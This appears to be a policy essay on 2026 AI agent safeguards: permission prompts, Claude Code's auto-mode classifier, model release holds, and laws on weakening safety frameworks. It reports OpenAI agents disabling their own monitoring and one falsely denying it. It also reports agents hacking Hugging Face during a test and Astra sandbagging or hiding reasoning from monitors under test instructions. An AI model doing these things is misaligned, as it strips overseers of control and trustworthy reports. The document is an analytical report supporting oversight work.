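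In practice, people approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% by August. Most commands are harmless and users should approve them, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, and the testers knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

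The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well however long the session lasted.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since team and enterprise customers who use the classifier submit about 25% more code changes. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful with their own files to match the classifier.

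Requiring commands to pass both checks would not help much either. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. Some commands are evidently hard for both to catch.

Tired users also switch the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. These permissions are easier to relax than to tighten, because a user can write a standing rule in a moment of irritation, and it stays in force until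 someone remembers to delete it.

Human sign-off is therefore a weak release condition when people have to give it hundreds of times a day. A nuclear operator rarely has to reset a tripped reactor and knows that something has gone wrong, but a programmer facing an eightieth prompt has no such warning. People do pay attention to some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than commands and give users more to disagree with, which suggests reserving human approval for a few important decisions.

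### A classifier in the user's place

Anthropic's solution was auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews the agent's actions and the user gets far fewer prompts. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans since August 2026. Anthropic also stopped charging those users for the extra computing the classifier uses, which removed one reason to turn auto mode off.

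The agent can read files and edit project files without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. Any action the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user has asked for it. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting code branches in bulk. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions.

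Auto mode also sets aside the user's broadest standing rules while it is on. The classifier should never approve the most serious actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user is the weaker judge, but has more reason than usual to read a prompt that appears after three blocks.

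The classifier makes two passes. The first is quick and errs towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second is slower and re-examines only what the first has blocked, so it can only release actions. It cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%, though the 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases. Anthropic accepted more missed dangerous actions in exchange for fewer interruptions, and published the figures for both.

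Anthropic then compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

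In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, perhaps because the user had asked for a general tidy-up or had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic reports that it has not found a rewording of the classifier's instructions that fixes this without making the classifier worse overall.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

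In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. Both happened during internal coding tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that each agent considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then mistook a routine instruction for permission to weaken it.

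In the first case, on 3 October, someone told an agent not to send messages while it searched a chat history. The agent treated this as a reason to stop automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. In the second, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent removed the monitoring while moving a program to match an existing design, then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish its task, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

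The first case shows how a rule that makes restraint easy to request can go wrong. An instruction not to send messages is a request for more restraint, so it would need little scrutiny under a rule like the one in Claude's constitution. But the agent relaxed a safeguard when it applied the instruction to the alerts. Whether an instruction tightens or relaxes safeguards depends on what the agent applies it to, so an agent needs separate permission for anything that affects its monitoring, even if the original request sounded cautious.

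*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately, and that no system stopped either run. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent started new work with monitoring turned off, so the company was still monitoring the agent but not the new work.

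Any agent that can switch off its monitor has the authority to relax that safeguard, whether or not anyone meant to grant it. If the agent misreads an instruction, that misreading can both cause a mistake and lead the agent to switch off the monitor that would have caught it. Asking the agent afterwards what it did is no substitute for monitoring, as the false denial in the second case showed. The decision to switch off the monitor has to belong to a person or system that the agent does not control.

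That decision also has to be explicit. Auto mode's classifier is outside the agent and cannot read its arguments, but it still misses dangerous actions when it infers consent from something the user said about another matter. OpenAI already required a separate reviewer, Auto-Review, for all internal use of Codex, and expected it to block attempts to bypass security measures. After the October cases, OpenAI gave the reviewer specific instructions on monitoring. If an approval names the safeguard, the task and how long the safeguard may be off, the agent and the reviewer have much less to infer.

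OpenAI's rules for outside developers are stricter in some respects. It advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to make those agents "fail closed", so that nothing goes ahead if the reviewer is unavailable. Its API can also stop an agent's conversation when monitoring finds signs of misalignment. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation, and the responsible person has to compare what the agent did with the intended work. The monitoring runs while the agent acts rather than beforehand, so a harmful action may already be complete when the conversation stops, and stopping does not undo it.

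OpenAI plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work that its agents launch inside the company, and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement. If agents can't interfere with the shutdown, an agent that removes its monitor will cause its own task to be shut down, whatever its reason.

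## Three stops in 2026 and how they were lifted

An automatic shutdown like that ends one agent's task, but three other stops in 2026 affected whole models. The US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models in June, OpenAI held back work on Astra in August, and Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model. The first two stops have ended. OpenAI had given general conditions for resuming work, but the Commerce Department appears to have published none.

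### OpenAI's hold on Astra

OpenAI's stop followed an accident in which agents running one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly large training runs and agents in use inside the company. A company that monitors only the models it considers dangerous will fail to monitor any dangerous model it underestimates.

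After the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

Astra caused a second stop soon after the breach, in which it had played no part. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended systems when given only a general goal. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted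 because it could not exclude the danger, but it also had to interrupt work already under way.

OpenAI planned to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also told the White House, though it had no obligation to. It paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements. By mid-August the company had imposed several holds.

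| What OpenAI stopped | What had to happen first | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models executing code or using internet tools in research clusters | OpenAI had to find each workload safe under new controls | One workload at a time |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Better-protected research environments and wider monitoring | After two weeks |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | The work had to meet them | One workload at a time, with safety work given priority |
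| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and tests had to provide more evidence of alignment | 28 August |
| Release of Astra | Safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | 3 September |

The security requirements were the clearest of these conditions, because engineers can check whether a program runs in isolation or whether a model's saved versions are encrypted. "More evidence of alignment" is much vaguer, and OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough.

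OpenAI's stated reason for restarting the largest run also differed from the condition it had set. As of 18 August, the restart depended on tests of the models' behaviour, checks on the safeguards and more evidence of alignment. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The same post includes encouraging alignment results for Astra, but the run was meant to train future versions, and OpenAI did not say that the restart had depended on those results.

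### The monitor that reads every token

OpenAI's new monitor first uses activation classifiers to check every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces. These classifiers read the model's internal activity, as the probe in Anthropic's filter does. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the whole course of the task for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

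OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule is one of the clearest asymmetric rules at any AI company, because the work stops unless a firm finding resolves the doubt. But people have to carry out the pause, and up to an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the deadline for acting. The rule also depends on the system giving the alert its highest priority, which it did not do in either of the October cases where agents weakened their own monitoring.

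The monitor uses roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output, though OpenAI says this varies a lot between workloads.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

Further tests confirmed that Astra was dangerous. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a test led by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file.

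OpenAI therefore couldn't lift the hold by showing that Astra was less capable than it had feared. It had to show that the safeguards were good enough, and it had three main results to support this:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, refused 59%.
- OpenAI built "honeypot" tests based on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.
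- In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected one of the model's actions, and the model had a chance to get round the reviewer. Astra never tried.

The honeypot result is the most relevant to the accident, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card saying that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

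Monitoring was meant to be a second layer of defence if the model's training failed, and in one respect it had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote less of it, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks on the honeypot. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

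Other tests went worse. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, the first stage of OpenAI's own monitoring system almost never detected it. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to do this secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". In tests where Astra was told to sabotage OpenAI's systems, it sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages the security team. These tests show what Astra can do when told to deceive, but OpenAI's other evidence suggests that without such instructions it misbehaves less often than Sol.

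The UK government's AI Security Institute also examined how easily Astra could be monitored, and found abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about whether monitoring would work overall.

The case for release was that Astra's better behaviour and OpenAI's extra safeguards outweighed the loss in monitoring. That may well be right, but the framework contains no method for weighing such gains against such a loss.

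The decision would have been up to OpenAI Leadership, acting on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. *Path to Astra* mentions neither group and presents the decision only as what "we believe".

OpenAI did not return to its earlier safeguards when it lifted the hold on the model. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and it continued the new monitoring inside the company and for outside users. At the start of September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs. OpenAI expected to loosen some of the protections later, since it wrote that they would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

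### Anthropic's condition and the government's

In the same year, Anthropic's most capable models had to satisfy both the company and the US government. Anthropic first offered Mythos only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. It opened general access to models of this class in June, once it had stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company both set this condition and decided when it had met it.

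Within days, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or transfer them to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

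The order did not cover US citizens, but they lost access too. Anthropic could not easily restrict the models by nationality, so it disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026).

The public never learned exactly what triggered the order. The government did not publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and Anthropic said only that the order cited "national security authorities". *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) mentions a wider concern in Washington that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models.

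The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On Friday 26 June it let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes this letter, which came 18 days after the first letter. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

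Accounts differ on why the government changed its mind. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Lutnick said that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). The word could refer to the model's safety, who was allowed to use it, or something else. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded the officials.

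It is clearer who decided. Lutnick signed both the letter that imposed the controls and the letter that ended them. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision to impose them and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government imposed the controls quickly, on secret grounds, and lifted them quickly too. Lifting them does not appear to have required more authority or evidence than imposing them, so the order was not a ratchet.

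Anthropic and the government had separate conditions for allowing the models to be used, and both had to be met. Anthropic had already judged its safeguards good enough when the order arrived, but this did not restore access. Nor could Anthropic be sure that improving the safeguards would satisfy the government, unless officials had privately told it that this was what they wanted. The end of the controls shows that Lutnick's objection was gone, but because the public does not know what that objection was, outsiders can infer little about how safe the models were.

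A second veto can still catch an error a company makes in its own favour. The veto would be more useful if the government published its reasons and, as with any second all-clear, ran its own tests.

### Anthropic's pause and delay of November 2026

Anthropic imposed the third stop on itself. On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described a pause on general releases, a delay in training and a new waiting period. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, still considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks the industry has to slow down. These restrictions were voluntary because Anthropic had removed the commitment to pause from its policy in February.

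Anthropic will not release new frontier models generally until it has improved its misuse classifiers, which it found were not yet good enough for more capable models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei describing this requirement as "the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has no end date, so a deadline cannot end it before the classifiers are ready. But Anthropic sets the standard and decides when the classifiers meet it. The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

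Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei announced the delay. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the decision.

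Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". With that wording, the company needs a reason to keep waiting, whereas a promise not to start until it was satisfied would have required a reason to go ahead. The difference matters most if the January results are unclear, because training would then probably begin.

After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The limit does not cover safety research, so staff could use the time to test the model. But the restriction ends after 14 days whatever they find, unless Anthropic separately decides to extend it. Amodei calls this an experiment, and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen the period substantially.

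The delay will hurt Anthropic somewhat, but it is hard to say how much. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm to the business.

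Under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing when Anthropic had planned to start.

### How much time the delay buys

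The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working on better methods while the training run waits.

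If Anthropic keeps up the 14-day wait for the whole period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, the same group expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The effect would be much larger than the six-week delay's because the wait applies to every new frontier model, whereas the delay happens once.

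Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's takeoff model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. A longer wait adds less delay than one might expect, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These figures are very uncertain, and they measure only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed. Anthropic said that it delayed training mainly to improve security and alignment. If it used the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay is worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what Anthropic had improved by January. But the estimate does suggest that the delay gives governments and other companies little time to prepare.

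Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Lifland welcomes the wait as practice for longer ones, but also favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

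Amodei prefers targeted blocks to a general pause. He wants the US government to have the power to stop the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a "well-defined administrative process" that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The public could see no such process behind the order of 12 June. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that it can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

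An industry-wide pause would raise the same problem on a larger scale. According to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 AI Safety Index, calls for such a pause don't specify what conditions would lift it or who would judge whether they had been met.

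## What the law requires when a safety commitment is weakened

Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer has to explain changes to its safety framework, but it needs no better reason to weaken the framework than to strengthen it. The US Clean Water Act, by contrast, has restricted the weakening of pollution permits since 1987.

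### California's 30-day rule

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

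California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to review it at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't have to give notice beforehand, get anyone's consent or send the change to the state. A weaker framework could therefore apply for a month before outsiders learn of it. Anthropic's own amendment rule is stricter on this point, since it requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

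The law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the company first decides whether a change counts. Anthropic described its exclusion of sophisticated insiders in May 2025 as a minor revision. A company that took the same view today might conclude that it owed no justification. The law also sets no standard for the justification, so a company could write that its rivals were moving faster. But it must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith.

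A company violates the law if it breaks its own framework or fails to publish a material change to it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. It is therefore legally safer for a company to amend a commitment than to break it. If the law had been in force in August 2025, California could have sought a penalty when xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. If xAI had deleted the limit first, the law would have required it only to publish the change and explain it.

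Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks have some protection if they object. They may go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Those activities could include weakening a safety commitment, even if the company lawfully published the change, but SB 53 gives the state no power to reverse it.

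### New York and the EU

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same rule on material modifications as SB 53, including the 30-day deadline. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

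New York requires somewhat more detail than California. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules, including one requiring developers to send it their frameworks, but the act gives the office no power to reject changes to them.

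The EU's Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance in another way. Signatories to the safety chapter commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework, updating it and notifying the European Commission's AI Office of it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Code. For each update, they must write a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the AI Office unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may get only a summary, and only where publishing one helps to manage the risks.

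The "state-of-the-art" requirement comes closest to restricting relaxation because it applies to every version of a company's text. A company that dropped a safeguard its peers had kept would find it hard to defend the new version. But the standard is current practice, not the company's previous version, so if all the leading companies weakened the same commitment, the requirement would probably weaken too.

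The AI Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. These fines are for breaching the Act, and departing from the voluntary Code is not automatically a breach.

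| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enforcement of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Notice before a change | None | None | None |
| Deadline after a change | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days |
| Reasons | Published justification | Published justification | Changelog |
| Who receives the new text | The public | The public, and a state office if it makes a rule to that effect | The AI Office, with at most a summary for the public |
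| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| Is relaxing harder than tightening? | No | No | No, but every version must be state of the art |

### Enforcement and changes up to December 2026

No authority appears to have penalised a developer over its framework. One possible test case came in the second month SB 53 was in force, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and narrowly interpreted the requirement for misalignment safeguards in its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI was then relying on that framework to comply with SB 53, the Attorney General could have asked a court whether the interpretation was correct, but the court would have ruled only after the release.

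SB 53 was also too narrow to cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It has to report deception by a model only if the model uses the deception to defeat the developer's controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

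California has since moved towards stricter rules. In September 2026 the governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requested advice on having independent organisations verify the frameworks. The state announced the resulting recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would let the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and order an emergency shutdown. A company that had promised more than the baseline could still weaken its framework to that level, but no further.

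On 7 December, a state legislator introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. The summary in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) lists risk assessments before internal use, state-assigned evaluators inside the largest companies and emergency orders, but no limit on weakening a framework. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the bill and notes that the state's Attorney General is co-sponsoring it.

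Congress could override the state rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York enacted the RAISE Act, according to National Law Review. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended preempting state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. Congress does not appear to have acted on the recommendation. If it did, companies might no longer have to justify a weakened commitment to anyone in the United States.

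### Anthropic's two frameworks

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its detailed commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher calls the legal document significantly thinner because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, since Anthropic designed the document to be easy to comply with. She also objects that the law doesn't stop a company from weakening a commitment that has become inconvenient, and that a $1 million penalty is a small deterrent to a company like OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion.

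When Anthropic announced the new document in December 2025, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would still describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that exceeded or differed from the law. Keeping the two documents separate also has a practical argument behind it. Anthropic has disclosed four lapses from its first year under the policy. If the policy had been its legal framework under SB 53, each lapse could have cost it up to $1 million. A company facing that risk would have reason to promise less and perhaps to disclose less.

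Keeping its legal framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy did not make it easier for Anthropic to drop the policy's commitment to pause, as it did in February 2026. If the policy had been the legal framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic only to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published its reasons anyway. The separation matters more when Anthropic leaves the policy unchanged but fails to follow it, because the Attorney General cannot seek a penalty just for a breach of the voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements still covers what Anthropic writes in the policy about managing catastrophic risks, so it could be liable for describing a safeguard it does not have.

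OpenAI similarly has a Frontier Governance Framework for the new laws alongside its Preparedness Framework. It is unclear whether documents like these are specific enough to meet New York's requirement to describe safeguards "in detail."

### The anti-backsliding rule for water permits

Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works that discharges into a river needs a permit, which lasts up to five years and limits the pollutants it may release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes national guidelines for many industries, but where none existed, officials had to set limits using their own professional judgement. Some later guidelines were looser than the limits already in the permits, and companies wanted the looser limits.

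In 1987 Congress added an anti-backsliding rule, section 402(o), to the Clean Water Act. If an official set a permit's limit by professional judgement, regulators may not loosen it when they renew or modify the permit just because the EPA has since published looser guidelines. The rule also protects limits set to keep a particular river or lake clean enough. A separate provision lets regulators loosen those limits, but only if the water will still reach its quality standard or, where it already meets the standard, if the change fits the state's policy against letting clean water deteriorate.

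Section 402(o) also has its own exceptions. A regulator may loosen a limit if:

- the facility has changed materially and substantially since the permit was issued, in a way that justifies a looser limit
- information that was unavailable at the time would have justified a looser limit, though revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count
- the regulator made a technical mistake or misread the law when setting the limit by professional judgement
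- events outside the permit holder's control make a looser limit necessary, and no remedy is reasonably available
- the permit holder has received one of several special modifications listed in the Act, such as one for discharges of heat
- the permit holder installed the required treatment equipment and ran it properly but still could not meet the limit, in which case the new limit may match what it achieved.

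Even then, the new limit must not be looser than the current national guidelines allow, and it must not cause a breach of the water's quality standard.

The exclusion of test methods is particularly relevant to AI. Without it, a polluter could switch to a less sensitive test and present the lower reading as new information. An AI company could do the same with the evaluation that had triggered a safeguard.

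The rule has applied to permit renewals for nearly four decades, and the EPA's regulations extend a similar principle to other permit conditions. The rule's effect on water quality is hard to measure because the permits and national guidelines would have reduced pollution without it. Disputes are often about whether new information is really new, or whether two limits are comparable.

Permit holders complain that the rule discourages voluntary improvement. Suppose a sewage works may release 10 milligrams of a pollutant per litre but releases only 6. The rule applies to the limit, not the plant's actual releases, so the plant may go back up to 10. But if the regulator responds to the good results by writing a limit of 7 into the next permit, the rule makes that limit hard to relax. A manager who expects the town to grow may therefore prefer not to show what the plant can do. Colorado addresses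 a related worry by giving treatment plants more time to meet later limits if they reduce nutrient pollution early.

The same incentive would affect an AI company considering an experimental safeguard. Suppose the safeguard costs $1 million a month and is equally likely to be worth $1.5 million a month to the company or nothing. If the company can drop it after a month's trial, it can expect to gain $2.5 million over a year. If a ratchet without a trial period forces the company to keep the safeguard for the whole year, it can expect to lose $3 million, so it won't introduce the safeguard.

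### What an anti-backsliding rule for AI might look like

The following is only an illustration, adapted from section 402(o).

1. A developer may not replace a published safety commitment with a less protective one unless (a) the model or its use has changed in a way that justifies this, (b) new evidence shows that the commitment was stricter than the danger required, (c) the commitment rested on a technical mistake, or (d) the developer built the promised safeguard and ran it properly, but it could not meet the promised standard.
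2. A new test, a new threshold or a competitor's conduct does not count as new evidence by itself.
3. The developer must publish the old and new wording, the exception it relies on and its evidence 30 days before the change. An independent body may refuse the change during that time.
4. The developer may tighten a commitment at once. It may also mark a new safeguard as a trial and withdraw it freely within a year.
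5. If it is unclear whether a change tightens or relaxes a commitment, the rule treats it as a relaxation.

The list leaves out the Clean Water Act's exception for events outside the permit holder's control. A company doesn't control its rivals, so it could use that exception to make the argument the second provision is meant to exclude.

Under such a rule, Anthropic would have needed someone else's agreement to remove its commitment to pause. Karnofsky argued that the old design was faulty, which might have qualified as a technical mistake. His point that the tests had become inconclusive would have been a weaker justification, because an inconclusive test does not show that the danger is smaller. Anthropic could not have used exception (d) to justify relaxing its commitment to protect against state-backed thieves, because it had not built that protection and then found it inadequate.

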